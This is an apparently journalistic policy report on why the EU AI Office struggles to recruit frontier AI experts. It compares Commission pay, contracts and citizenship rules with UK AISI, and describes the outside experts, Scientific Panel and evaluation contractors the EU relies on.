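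ELLIS, a network founded in 2018, tries to connect machine-learning researchers through local units and a joint doctoral programme. One of its centres is Tübingen, in southern Germany, which has an ELLIS institute and part of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. In France, the national computer science institute Inria has machine-learning teams in several cities.

These groups rarely have the computing power to train a frontier model, but a supervisor can use much of their work. Researchers need only ordinary access to a model to look for ways around its safeguards, and they can study the inner workings of smaller models whose weights are public. Verification, the field of the AI Office's adviser Abate, is also an academic subject. Academics usually lack experience of a developer's internal practice, such as how it decides that a model is safe enough to release. A smaller number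 of people gain some of that experience at think tanks and organisations that specialise in evaluating models.

Universities have trouble keeping frontier AI researchers and engineers. SwissCore's *The AI Talent Equation*, which summarises a report on AI talent in European science, explains that industry attracts graduates with higher pay, better career prospects and resources such as proprietary datasets that academics cannot get. Public authorities face the same competition. When a researcher leaves Tübingen for a company in Munich, the EU has one fewer expert who is independent of the companies the Commission supervises, even though the move does not appear as a loss in migration statistics.

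### London, Oxford and Zurich

Some of the most important centres of frontier AI in Europe are outside the EU. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and the 2025 study lists its Gemini 2.0 Pro among the UK's models. UK AISI is also in London, and no EU city has two comparable employers that an evaluator could move between. Desmarais puts the UK's AI workforce at roughly 145,000, the third-largest in the world. Pal and colleagues see Germany catching up with the UK in Tier 2, but their comparison again does not show what the engineers work on.

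Oxford has a large community of researchers in AI safety and governance. Zurich has ETH, a leading technical university, and research staff from several American companies. Much depends on a few individuals. OpenAI opened its Zurich office in late 2024 with three researchers it had hired from Google DeepMind, and within a year all three had left for Meta.

Many statistics for "Europe" include the UK and Switzerland, which can make the EU's own position look better than it is. The distinction matters less for recruitment, since an EU citizen working in London can still apply to the Commission. Three of the four technical experts whom the AI Office is known to have hired, Abate, Brauner and Grosse-Holz, came from the UK. Four people are too few to establish a pattern, and the office may have hired others from Munich or Paris whose names are not public. Still, the three hires from the UK are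 consistent with where the relevant employers are.

### What the Expert Forum found

In April 2026 the AI Office convened an Expert Forum on Frontier AI to discuss Europe's position. Its members come from European AI developers, industry, investment firms, research institutes and think tanks, and sit alongside representatives of the Member States and the Commission. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (15 July 2026) summarises the views of more than 100 experts.

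They concluded that the EU produces world-class research and trains a significant share of the world's AI talent, but that most frontier development takes place elsewhere. They named computing infrastructure and the energy to run it as the most urgent priorities for the next two years. They also wanted the EU to remove obstacles to investment in growing companies, provide legal certainty about training data, and attract and keep more talent. Some suggested backing a few high-risk projects in which Europe could lead, including alternatives to the current approach to AI.

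This order of priorities makes sense for the workforce too. If the EU trains more doctoral students in machine learning but has nowhere for them to work on the largest models, many of the most ambitious will leave. Computing infrastructure would give them a reason to stay, and the Commission could later hire some of them. That could take years, but the AI Office already has to supervise developers. In the short term, a successful European developer might even make it harder for the office to recruit by offering the same people higher pay.

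The forum's members included European developers and investors, who had their own reasons to stress investment. Their mandate covered Europe's competitiveness, sovereignty and security, not enforcing the AI Act. But they told the Commission that frontier AI had to become a political priority, with enough capacity "within and across institutions" to act on it. They expected the next one to two years to be decisive. The Commission says the report does not reflect its official position, and plans to prioritise the recommendations before carrying them out with others.

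### Movement between Europe and the United States

Pal and colleagues report that more AI workers are moving from the US to Europe than in the other direction, for the first time in the period they studied, but they give no numbers. For years, earlier studies had described a brain drain from Europe to the US.

The March 2026 analysis by Revelio Labs also shows the reversal, but it covers tech workers in general and counts web developers the same as frontier AI researchers. Migration between Europe and the US has fallen in both directions since 2023, and the balance changed because moves to the US fell more steeply. Science|Business describes Europe's resulting net gain as very small.

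The interface study also reports that the share of US workers switching to a job abroad rose from just under 3% in 2021 to nearly 6% in 2025. CBS News explains that this is a share of people changing jobs, in all occupations, and includes people who work remotely for an American company from another country. It does not show how many AI researchers moved to Europe.

Europe's reported loss of senior people is even harder to confirm. The case for it rests mainly on the attractions of the US, where, as Kroet reports, most of the top laboratories, computing clusters and frontier projects are located, and where pay is higher. These attractions explain why experienced researchers would leave, but not how many have left or returned. Some evidence from Revelio Labs points the other way, since tech workers who move from the US to Europe are more often in mid-career or senior positions than other Americans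 who make the move. But the analysis does not compare these senior arrivals with the senior tech workers who leave Europe, so it cannot establish a net gain or loss.

Researchers seem to be choosing the US at the start of their careers. Learning News' *US PhD graduates turn away from Europe despite rising demand*, which also uses Revelio Labs data, reports that the share of US doctoral graduates taking their first job in Europe is still falling, even though European employers are advertising more posts that require a doctorate. It covers all subjects, so it is no better evidence about frontier AI than the figures for tech workers. Together, the data show that the outflow of tech workers to the US has slowed, but whether Europe is gaining or losing people with frontier experience remains unknown. That group is so small that a few dozen moves a year could determine whether Europe has a net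 gain or loss.

Fortune (2025) argues that bringing back Europeans who work in America, as European governments often hope to do, will not be enough, because they are only a small share of the world's AI researchers who are willing to move. Employers in Munich or Amsterdam can recruit worldwide, and many already do. Only 49.8% of Germany's AI professionals took their first degree in Germany, according to Pal and colleagues, and almost 30% of Ireland's took theirs in India. The degree is only a proxy for where people come from, and many of those who studied outside Germany did so in another EU country. But the Commission generally has to hire EU citizens, which rules out part of the workforce in Europe's AI hubs.

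## Why does the Commission struggle to hire frontier AI experts?

The citizenship rule is only one explanation for the AI Office's slow growth. Officials, MEPs and recruitment specialists also blame low pay, a lack of funded posts, slow procedures, the location in Brussels and short contracts. The right remedy depends on the cause. Higher pay will not make the office larger if it has too few posts, and new posts will stay empty if good candidates give up waiting.

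### The four kinds of staff

The Commission employs officials, temporary agents and contract agents, and it borrows seconded national experts. EUR-Lex's *Regulation No 31 (EEC), 11 (EAEC)* (2026) sets out the rules for the first three groups. It is the current version of a 1962 law and contains the Staff Regulations and the Conditions of Employment of Other Servants.

Officials hold permanent posts, usually after passing an open competition. Temporary agents fill vacant posts for a set time or do highly specialised work, according to the European Commission's (2026) vacancy notice for a legal officer. Contract agents do specialised work where there are too few officials, or do administrative and manual work. The AI Office's technology specialists are contract agents in group IV, the highest of four function groups.

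Seconded national experts come on loan from national administrations. In 2024 the European Commission asked for 20 for the AI Office: six technology specialists, seven legal officers and seven policy specialists. They could stay for one year, extendable to four. Secondment adds staff quickly, but the Commission can only borrow experts whom national administrations already have and are willing to lend.

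### Pay

Suppose an engineer with eight years' experience moves from Germany to Brussels with her husband to work as a technology specialist. If she is hired as a contract agent in function group IV, she would start at grade 14, the starting grade for people with 5 to 17 years' experience, according to the European Defence Agency's pay guide, *Remuneration* (2025). The basic salary at that grade has been €5,034 a month since July 2025, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *2025 annual update of the remuneration and pensions* (2025).

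She would also get two allowances. The household allowance is €241 plus 2% of basic salary, according to Fusion for Energy's *Remuneration* (2025), a similar guide from another EU body, so she would get €342. The expatriation allowance, for staff who work outside their own country, is 16% of basic salary, according to EU Jobs Aggregator's *How EU Salaries Work*, which adds €805. Her total would be about €6,180 a month, or €74,000 a year.

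She would pay EU tax and social contributions on this, but no national income tax. In 2024, artificialintelligenceact.eu put the take-home pay of someone in her position at about €4,670 a month. The pay scale has risen since, so she would probably now take home around €5,000 a month, or €60,000 a year. With two children under six, the 2024 figure was €1,500 a month higher.

For comparison, the AI Safety Institute, as UK AISI was then called, advertised a technical job in 2024 at £85,000 to £115,000. About half was the normal civil service salary, and the rest an allowance. After UK income tax and national insurance, but before pension contributions, the employee would keep roughly £60,000 to £74,000 (€68,000 to €85,000). By the EU's own adjustment, living costs are 23% higher in the UK than in Brussels, so this would buy about as much as €55,000 to €69,000 does in Brussels.

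Frontier developers pay far more than the Commission. Transformer reports that technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year, and a few earn hundreds of millions. These packages usually include shares, and many employees earn less. The Centre for Future Generations expected that a suitable candidate for Lead Scientific Adviser could earn a six- or seven-figure sum at a leading company.

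| Job | Pay before tax, per year | Estimated take-home pay, per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office technology specialist: 5–17 years' experience, married, from another country | about €74,000 with allowances | about €60,000 |
| UK AISI technical post, 2024 | £85,000–115,000 (about €97,000–131,000) | €68,000–85,000, worth €55,000–69,000 at Brussels prices |
| Well-paid technical post at a frontier developer | more than $1 million (about €850,000) | depends on the country and the value of shares |

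On these figures, the AI Office pays less than a tenth of what a well-paid engineer earns at a frontier developer, but roughly as much as UK AISI after adjusting for tax and living costs. But the UK AISI salary figure is two years older, and UK AISI also hires more senior people, who probably earn more. A single Belgian would get neither allowance in the example, so the AI Office's offer would be clearly worse than UK AISI's.

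The Commission's pay scale also depends heavily on length of service. An engineer with four years' experience training models at a leading laboratory starts at grade 13, on €4,449 a month, the same pay as a contract agent in the same function group with four years of ordinary office work. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that the rigid scales leave little room to attract people from the private sector. This is a particular disadvantage when the office recruits young researchers.

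But the Commission could pay technical experts more without changing the pay scale. A new official at grade AD 8 starts at €8,911 a month, 77% more than the engineer in the example. Even a contract agent with more than 17 years' experience starts at only €6,445. The EU is now holding a competition to recruit at AD 8, and its personnel selection office, EPSO (2026), wants 240 successful candidates in AI and 254 in cybersecurity. The competition is not specifically for the AI Office, and most of the winners will probably not be frontier AI experts, since applicants can have degrees in subjects as varied as telecommunications and statistics, according to insider.gr's *Κομισιόν*. Still, it shows that technology specialists' pay is low partly because they are hired as contract agents.

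Dagens PS attributes the slow recruitment largely to the Commission's rigid pay scales, but offers no evidence from candidates who turned down a job. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the salaries would be good in almost any other sector but could not compete with what AI experts can earn. AI companies do pay more, but the AI Office does not have to match their salaries to hire people who would rather work for a public body.

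### Posts and money

The AI Office started without a budget increase. Kroet reported that when Denmark, Finland and Sweden asked in early 2024 how the Commission would pay for the office, it replied that the EU's budget plan for 2021 to 2027 provided no additional funding. At the time, the Commission expected the office to need about 100 people, 20 from within the Commission and 80 from elsewhere.

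Departments can also gain posts through redeployment. Each year the Commission moves 1% of its staff, about 330 people, to departments under particular pressure. In June 2026, РИА Новости's *ЕК увеличит штат в гендиректорате по оборонной промышленности, пишут СМИ* (2026), a Russian news agency's summary of a Politico report, listed the digital department among those due to grow, because of its work on the AI Act. The defence department was also due to gain staff in that round. The summary gives no figure for the AI Office.

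Transferring existing officials helps most with legal and administrative work, because few of them have ever worked on a frontier model. The Centre for Future Generations thought it highly unlikely that the EU institutions already employed a scientist qualified to be the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser.

The Commission also considers itself short of staff overall. In July 2026 Piotr Serafin, the commissioner responsible for staff, said it had about 1,500 fewer employees than in 2014 although demands on it had grown, according to mitk.am's *ԵՄ հանձնաժողովը քննարկում է պաշտոնյաներին այլ երկրներում աշխատելու գործուղելու հարցը* (2026). A department that asks for 40 more AI specialists therefore competes with many others for posts.

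The AI Office had less money to hire with than UK AISI, which began with £100 million, or about €114 million. The AI Office had €46.5 million, according to figures from the Centre for Future Generations that Transformer cites. The two sums may cover different periods and tasks, so they are only roughly comparable. The Commission also invited applications for roughly 40 jobs planned for 2027 before it knew whether it could fund them, which is further evidence that funding matters for hiring.

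### Months of procedure

Applicants for the 2027 jobs have to both fill in the AI Office's form and register in EPSO's database. When a job becomes vacant, the best matches may face a multiple-choice test, an interview or both, according to the European Commission's call. A successful applicant could start between January and December 2027, about four to fifteen months after the application deadline of 8 September 2026.

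Earlier hiring rounds were also slow. The Commission tentatively expected technology specialists who applied by March 2024 to start that autumn (Kroet, 2024, *Clarity on head of AI Office likely after summer*), but it was still recruiting them in December. It also advertised legal and policy jobs that month, and planned interviews for early 2025 and the first starting dates for that spring.

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that some potential recruits took other jobs while they waited. He did not say how many, and his organisation campaigns for stronger AI regulation, so he has an interest in drawing attention to the office's staffing problems. But Serafin also thinks EPSO's long procedures make it harder for the Commission to compete for talent. He was speaking about the Commission in general, but frontier AI researchers probably have more alternatives than most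 applicants.

The route to a permanent post is even longer. EPSO's *Apply for the ICT competition (AD8)* lists an application period from 8 September to 13 October 2026 and a deadline of 14 January 2027 for supporting documents. Candidates take tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning, then a multiple-choice test in their field and a test of written communication. Successful candidates go on a reserve list, which does not guarantee that an institution will recruit them.

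These tests are a fair way to choose among thousands of graduates. But an experienced researcher with a standing offer from a developer has little reason to practise number puzzles for a place on a list, and the puzzles reveal little about whether she can evaluate a model. EPSO is also busy with a much larger graduate competition, which attracted 174,727 applications, according to *EPSO Competitions 2026* by EU Training, a company that follows these competitions. EU Training expects EPSO to concentrate on that competition before moving on to all the others it had planned.

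### Citizenship, languages and national balance

In its call for 2027, the Commission accepts only citizens of EU Member States. It set the same condition for the Lead Scientific Adviser, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI* (2024). This excludes most British citizens, as well as the Americans, Indians and others who work at AI companies in London, Zurich or Munich.

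EU institutions can make exceptions to employ people from outside the EU under certain conditions, as the Commission pointed out in 2023 after appointing the American economist Fiona Scott Morton as its chief competition economist. She withdrew after President Emmanuel Macron of France and others objected to an American holding a post with influence over fines on US technology companies. *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* (Kroet, 2025), which recounts this episode, reports that the Commission also wanted a European as its lead scientific adviser on AI.

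AI Office staff also help decide whether to fine American companies, so an exception for an American evaluator could meet the same resistance. However, members of the Scientific Panel, who advise the office from outside, need not be EU citizens, although 80% must come from EU or EFTA countries (EFTA comprises Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland), according to *Concurso para peritos do painel científico da IA da Comissão Europeia*, a notice from Portugal's science foundation, FCT.

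UK AISI advertises that it can work with "nearly all nationalities" in many technical roles. Nationality is probably one of the more important differences between it and the Commission, because few people have frontier experience and they come from all over the world. Siddhi Pal, a co-author of the interface studies, told Transformer that even if the Commission had the capacity to hire more people, the pool of AI talent with European nationality was very small. That is plausible for people with frontier experience, but not for AI engineers in general.

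The language rule excludes fewer people. Contract agents must know one official EU language thoroughly and a second well enough to do their job. For most Europeans working in AI, the second language is English, so the rule mainly affects native English speakers who have not learned another language.

Transformer also reports pressure to balance hires among the EU's 27 nationalities, which it says has slowed hiring and narrowed the choice of candidates. Baneth doubted that any formal rule required this and thought an unspoken political wish for varied perspectives was more likely. In its notice for a legal officer, the Commission encourages applications from 14 under-represented Member States but reserves no posts for them and promises to choose on merit.

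Germany, the Netherlands and Ireland are among the 14, so the pressure for balance could help the office hire from some of Europe's AI hubs. France is not on the list, which might slightly disadvantage someone from Mistral. Without an example of a good candidate whom the Commission rejected for their nationality, this is the weakest explanation.

### Brussels

The AI Office's jobs are in Brussels, and few of Europe's AI engineers live there. Pal told Transformer that those who stay in Europe often choose London, Paris, Cambridge, Amsterdam or Barcelona. New employees may have to move their families and persuade their partners to change jobs. If they later leave the AI Office, they will probably have to move again to work on frontier models.

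But Brussels is cheaper than several of these places. The EU adjusts its staff's pay for local living costs, which it estimates are 12% higher in Munich than in Brussels, about 13% higher in the Netherlands and almost 31% higher in Ireland. An engineer moving from Dublin could therefore accept a noticeably lower salary without becoming poorer.

The Commission allows some remote work, though its job notices give Brussels as the place of employment. Three of the office's known technical experts came from the UK, so some people are willing to move to Brussels. Recruitment statistics do not include people who rule out Brussels before applying, so their number is unknown.

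### Short contracts

Technology specialists start on a one-year contract, with a nine-month probationary period, and can stay in these posts for at most six years. Those who joined in late 2024 will reach that limit around the end of 2030, when they will know more about enforcing the Act against model developers than almost anyone else. To stay at the Commission, they would have to find another type of post, for example by passing a competition for officials.

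Someone who would have to give up a permanent job in Munich has good reason to dislike these terms. But short contracts alone cannot explain why UK AISI hired more people, since its 2024 advertisement offered only 12 to 24 months, with no suggestion of a permanent post. Short contracts may matter less in London, where researchers can look for a job at Google DeepMind when their contracts end. Many people in AI also expect to change employers every few years, so six years is a long time for them.

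Conflict-of-interest rules for the jobs planned for 2027 may discourage candidates who own shares in an AI developer or hope to work for one afterwards, although the Commission does not specify the restrictions in its call. Such rules make sense for a body that supervises developers, but the field is so small that they affect many of the people who know most about frontier models.

### What the comparison with UK AISI can show

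UK AISI reported about 250 staff in August 2025, when it was less than two years old, and about 90 of them were technical, according to Transformer. The AI Office hired 27 technology specialists in 2024. The two categories may not match exactly, but the gap is too large to be explained by differences in definition.

The institute's recruits include Geoffrey Irving, from DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who had worked at OpenAI. Neither could have expected the institute to match those companies' pay. A public body can evidently hire people from frontier developers at a much lower salary, so the developers' high pay cannot fully explain why the AI Office struggles to hire.

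It is harder to tell which of UK AISI's advantages helped it hire experts. It had more money, accepted more nationalities, could add an allowance to civil service pay and was in London. The British government also exempted it from much of the usual bureaucracy, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer the result was like "great startups within government". UK AISI had all these advantages at once, so comparing just two institutions can't separate their effects.

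The work at the AI Office also differs from that at UK AISI. UK AISI has no regulatory powers, so its researchers can test models without preparing evidence for a fine, and developers may be more open with it because it cannot punish them. The AI Office's technical staff have to write for lawyers and case managers and defend their findings against companies' objections. Many researchers would probably prefer the British job, but some may prefer the AI Office because it can make a developer change its model.

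Friederike Grosse-Holz moved from UK AISI to the AI Office, but at least two people moved in the opposite direction in 2025. Two is a small share of the AI Office's workforce of more than 125, but it would be 7% of the 27 technology specialists if both were specialists. Transformer does not report why they left. Both had already been willing to work in Brussels on a Commission contract, so UK AISI must have offered them something better, whether in pay, prospects or the work itself.

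### Too few posts, too few applicants or too much delay?

The Commission has not had trouble attracting applications. Lucilla Sioli, now head of the AI Office, said in May 2024 that it had received more than 500 applications for data scientist and other jobs, many from young people. Its most senior technology official also reported applications "flooding in", according to MLex's *EU's AI office taking shape but it faces challenges*. If all 500 applicants had applied for the technical jobs, and nobody else had applied in the second round, there would have been more than 18 applicants for each of the 27 technology specialists hired.

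These figures do not show how many applicants could have evaluated a frontier model, because they count a recent data science graduate the same as a researcher with five years at an AI developer. But the office is willing to hire technology specialists early in their careers. At that level, the main constraint seems to be a lack of funded posts, so with more money the office could probably hire more able beginners.

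A shortage of posts cannot explain the delay in appointing a Lead Scientific Adviser, a senior role requiring at least 15 years' experience. The post existed from the start, and the Commission received dozens of applications for it, according to Kroet, but took 19 months after the deadline to announce an appointment. Perhaps few applicants were good enough, perhaps the best withdrew, or perhaps officials took too long to decide. If few EU citizens are qualified, a slow procedure would do more harm, because each candidate who gives up is hard to replace.

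The Commission's public explanations are consistent with this. Its officials emphasised the number of applications, Serafin blamed slow selection, and in 2024 the Commission acknowledged that it had no additional funding. None of them suggested that Europe lacks suitable people. Outside observers such as Pal and Baneth put more weight on the shortage of candidates, but they were referring to specialists with rare skills, whereas Sioli was counting everyone who applied.

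The New York Times found, in the article that Uuk summarises, that budget and staffing limits have hampered enforcement. It is unclear how much of the problem is a lack of funding for posts and how much is difficulty filling them. Recruitment in 2027 could help answer this. If the budget pays for the roughly 40 jobs and the office fills them within a few months, money was probably the main obstacle. If many of the technical jobs are still vacant at the end of 2027, pay, citizenship or the procedure must be a bigger problem than the early application numbers suggested.

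## Which outside experts does the EU rely on, and how far can they fill the gap?

The EU can work with outside experts it would struggle to hire, because they don't need a funded post at the Commission, a place on an EPSO list or, often, an EU passport. One example is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian and one of the most cited AI researchers. Outside experts led the drafting of the GPAI Code of Practice. They also advise the AI Office through the Scientific Panel, and build and run tests under contract. They can supply much of the technical knowledge the office lacks, but they cannot make its decisions. The field is also so small that the same people and organisations fill several of these roles.

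### Think tanks, non-profits and evaluators

Much of Europe's expertise in governing frontier AI is in think tanks and non-profits, which publish proposals, comment on draft rules and supply members for expert groups. The independent organisations that test models for dangerous capabilities are mostly American or British.

| Organisation | Main location | Relevant work |
|---|---|---|
| CEPS | Brussels | EU policy research, including on the AI workforce |
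| Centre for Future Generations | Brussels | policy proposals on advanced AI |
| interface | Berlin | technology policy and AI talent |
| Pour Demain | Switzerland and Brussels | proposals on the AI Office's resources |
| Future of Life Institute | United States, with a Brussels team | campaigns for stronger AI rules, and a newsletter on the AI Act |
| SaferAI | Paris | risk models and risk management |
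| GovAI | United Kingdom | AI governance research and threat modelling |
| Apollo Research | London | tests of whether models deceive their users |
| METR | Berkeley, California | tests of how well models work on their own |
| FAR.AI | Berkeley, California | safety research and red-teaming |
| SecureBio | Cambridge, Massachusetts | tests of models' biological knowledge |
| Epoch AI | United States | data on AI progress |

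Most of these organisations are small. Find a Tender, the British government's procurement site, lists SaferAI as a small or medium-sized enterprise, which means it has fewer than 250 employees. The listing is for a contract that SaferAI won in October 2025 as the only bidder, which the government justified by citing an absence of competition "for technical reasons". Governments sometimes use that clause for convenience, so one contract is weak evidence. But if even the UK, with about 90 technical staff at UK AISI, saw only one possible supplier for a piece of work, the Commission cannot expect much choice.

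The non-profits depend on donations, often from a few large donors. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Coefficient Giving, an American funder called Open Philanthropy until 2025, has made grants to FAR.AI, GovAI, SecureBio and Epoch AI.

Universities supply lawyers as well as computer scientists. Michèle Finck, a law professor in Tübingen, is on the Scientific Panel, and academics from Leiden and Oxford work on one of the Commission's testing contracts.

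Fellowships offer younger people a way from these organisations into the institutions. The Talos Fellowship combines several weeks of online training in EU AI policy with a stay in Brussels and a placement at a think tank. GovAI runs three-month fellowships for people who want to work on AI governance. The Commission's Blue Book traineeship lasts five months and is open to graduates of all subjects. These programmes teach people how EU law is made and introduce them to possible employers. They mainly add governance expertise, because a few months in Brussels will not teach technical skills such as retraining a model so that it no longer refuses requests. The AI Office also needs funded posts before it can hire former fellows.

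### Who sits on the Scientific Panel

The Commission opened applications for the Scientific Panel on 16 June 2025 and appointed its 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). By then, the obligations for general-purpose AI providers had applied for ten months. The Panel first met shortly before the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

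The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required candidates to have a doctorate or equivalent experience, a record of scientific impact, and expertise in at least one of eight areas. These include model evaluation, cyber offence, the security of developers' own systems, and measuring the computing power used in training.

Candidates could not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one when they applied or during their two-year term. They had to declare their jobs, consultancy work and research funding over the past five years, as well as current investments and relevant interests of close relatives. A past job at a developer does not disqualify a candidate. Panel members Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton both used to work at OpenAI, so the Panel has some of the inside experience that is rare in the AI Office.

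Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), only nationals of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway count towards the required 80%, so Swiss members do not. Each country whose nationals count should have one to three members, if it has suitable applicants.

The European Commission's list has 47 members who are EU nationals, from all 27 Member States, and one each from Iceland and Norway. Together, these 49 members exceed the minimum by one. Canada, the UK and the US have two members each, and Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine have one each.

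Zenner, who advises an MEP and worked on the AI Act, criticised these quotas in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025), before the Commission chose the experts. He wrote that Member States had pressed for the quotas, and he doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply an expert on advanced AI. The Commission did appoint someone from each. Hundreds of people had applied and candidates needed expertise in only one area, so the quotas did not necessarily let weaker candidates in. They may have kept some non-Europeans out, since 11 of the 12 places open to them are taken.

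Nationality is also a poor guide to where members work. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is Irish, Lorenzo Pacchiardi is Italian and José Hernández-Orallo is Spanish, but the University of Cambridge lists all three as academics at one of its research centres. Mantas Mazeika counts as Lithuanian but works for the American Center for AI Safety (CAIS, 2026). Conversely, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany announced the selection of Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Zhijing Jin, who count as Egyptian, Ukrainian and Chinese.

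According to the Commission, most of the Panel's members work in academia, and the others work in organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society. Zenner had wanted independent evaluators on the Panel, and it has several. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, and Hjalmar Wijk comes from METR.

The Commission's list of members, last updated on 5 November 2026, still includes Alessandro Abate, who became the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser in the summer. If he is still a member, he can vote on alerts addressed to the office he works for. The independence rules concern ties to AI providers and do not mention ties to the Commission.

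### What the Panel can do

Panel members keep their main jobs. The regulation requires them to devote "the necessary effort" to their tasks but does not set a number of days. If all 60 gave two days a month, they would provide about as much working time as six or seven full-time employees.

The Commission pays Panel members only when it appoints them as lead (rapporteur) or contributor on a task that the AI Office has requested. It also reimburses travel. Members can start preparing a qualified alert, the Panel's most independent power, on their own initiative, but the regulation provides no pay for this.

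Three members who believe that a developer's tests understate its model's hacking ability can prepare an alert if they suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. They can also prepare one if they think the model meets the conditions for systemic risk, for example because its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations).

The Panel's experts need the AI Office's help to see the developer's internal results. A rapporteur can ask for the documents only with the support of a third of the Panel, or 20 members. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the documents and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office has two weeks to decide, and it can refuse. If it agrees, the Commission requests the documents from the developer, but only the rapporteur and the contributors can read them, and only for a limited time.

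The alert needs a simple majority, which is 31 votes if the Panel has all its members. With one rapporteur and two contributors, at least 28 of those votes would have to come from members who had not seen the confidential documents. The AI Office then has another two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert.

The Panel can avoid much of this procedure by relying on public evidence or its members' own tests. It is therefore better suited to alerting the AI Office to problems than to investigating them. Researchers who test new models throughout the year may notice a problem before the office does, and the office must respond to a formal alert. It can also request information from a developer without waiting for an alert.

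The Panel can also discuss new developments as they arise. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting on incidents in which people had lost control of models. It also discussed how well humans can monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable ones.

Individual members can do more than the Panel as a whole, because the Commission can appoint them to evaluate a model on its behalf. If this work could affect a member's impartiality in a current Panel task, the Commission must reassign that task. But an evaluation could take weeks, and a professor with teaching duties or the head of a non-profit may not have the time.

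### Who drafted the Code of Practice

Outside experts have so far had their greatest influence on the GPAI Code of Practice. In September 2024 the AI Office named 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs to lead four working groups, and they completed the Code in July 2025. The chairs were:

- Nuria Oliver of ELLIS Alicante in Spain and Alexander Peukert of Goethe University Frankfurt, for transparency and copyright;
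- Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna, for risk assessment;
- Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, for technical risk mitigation;
- Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, a former Dutch MEP, for risk management and governance within companies.

The vice-chairs included researchers from Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and GovAI. Two of the three groups on systemic risk had a chair who worked in North America, although the Code implements an EU law.

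Zenner attributes much of the Code's adoption to the vice-chairs, who he says had hands-on expertise and "put in countless hours". He offers no figures, but he followed the AI Act closely from inside the Parliament. Consultants, including Technopolis Group, also supported the drafters.

Outside experts were well suited to drafting the Code. The work had a deadline and a clear product, and the drafts were public, so other experts could point out mistakes. An investigation, by contrast, may have no fixed end, and much of the evidence is confidential. The Code's success is therefore weak evidence that outsiders could also carry out enforcement.

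Four of the 13 chairs and vice-chairs are now on the Scientific Panel: Bengio, Samwald, Céline Castets-Renard and Markus Anderljung. They know what each commitment in the Code was meant to achieve, which will help when a developer argues for a narrow reading. But they may be slower than newcomers to notice flaws in their own text.

### The contracts for technical assistance

In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for help assessing the risks of general-purpose AI models. Its *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice divides the work into six lots. Five each cover one type of risk, and the sixth covers software, cloud infrastructure and methods for testing agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps.

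For each risk, contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could cause harm and when the risk becomes too high. They add existing public tests to this framework and develop new ones that only the Commission can see, because a developer could train a model on a public test and a high score would then mean little. The contractors also write a standard procedure for risk assessments and regularly brief officials on new models and incidents. They carry out more complex work on request, such as red-teaming and uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task.

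Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* valued the tender at €9.08 million before bidding opened. licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a Romanian listing from July 2025, valued it at €9.33 million. Both are advance figures, so the signed contracts may be worth less.

FAR.AI was selected to lead the consortium on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026) reports that METR, EquiStamp and Epoch AI won contracts on loss of control. Technopolis leads the work on sociotechnical risks, which are harms that arise from the way people and institutions use AI.

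| Lot | Contractors | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio and SaferAI, with GovAI, Nemesys Insights and EquiStamp as subcontractors | FAR.AI |
| 2. Cyber offence | not given | European Commission |
| 3. Loss of control | METR, EquiStamp and Epoch AI | The Irish Times |
| 4. Harmful manipulation | FAR.AI as a subcontractor, lead not given | FAR.AI |
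| 5. Sociotechnical risks | Technopolis Group, with TNO, Algorithm Audit, WIK-Consult, Spark and academics from Leiden and Oxford | Technopolis Group |
| 6. Software and infrastructure for testing agents | not given | European Commission |

The lots on weapons and loss of control went mostly to American organisations, and the one on sociotechnical risks went mostly to European ones. This is consistent with where the evaluators are based. It also means the Commission depends on foreign organisations, which may have other priorities, for advice on some of the most serious risks. The EU contract was SecureBio's second major government award for such work, after one from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (SecureBio, 2026).

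The contracts run for about three years. If the money were divided equally, each lot would receive roughly €500,000 a year, less than a well-paid engineer at a frontier developer can earn. That could pay for a few specialists and some tests, but large uplift studies are expensive because they need many human participants.

The six lots together cost about €3 million a year, enough to pay around 40 technology specialists the €74,000 in the earlier example, not counting pensions, offices and computing. This rough comparison suggests that the Commission had reasons besides saving money to use contractors. It can sign a contract without creating a post, and the contractor can employ people of any nationality on its own pay scale.

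### Conflicts of interest

In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties urged the Commission to keep anyone with a conflict of interest off the Panel. It argued that AI companies had spent years funding academics and think tanks to influence regulators indirectly. In its view, such conflicts cannot be managed and must be eliminated, and companies would successfully challenge decisions if the Panel was not impartial. As a precedent, it cited a March 2024 judgment in a pharmaceuticals case against the Commission and the EU's medicines agency.

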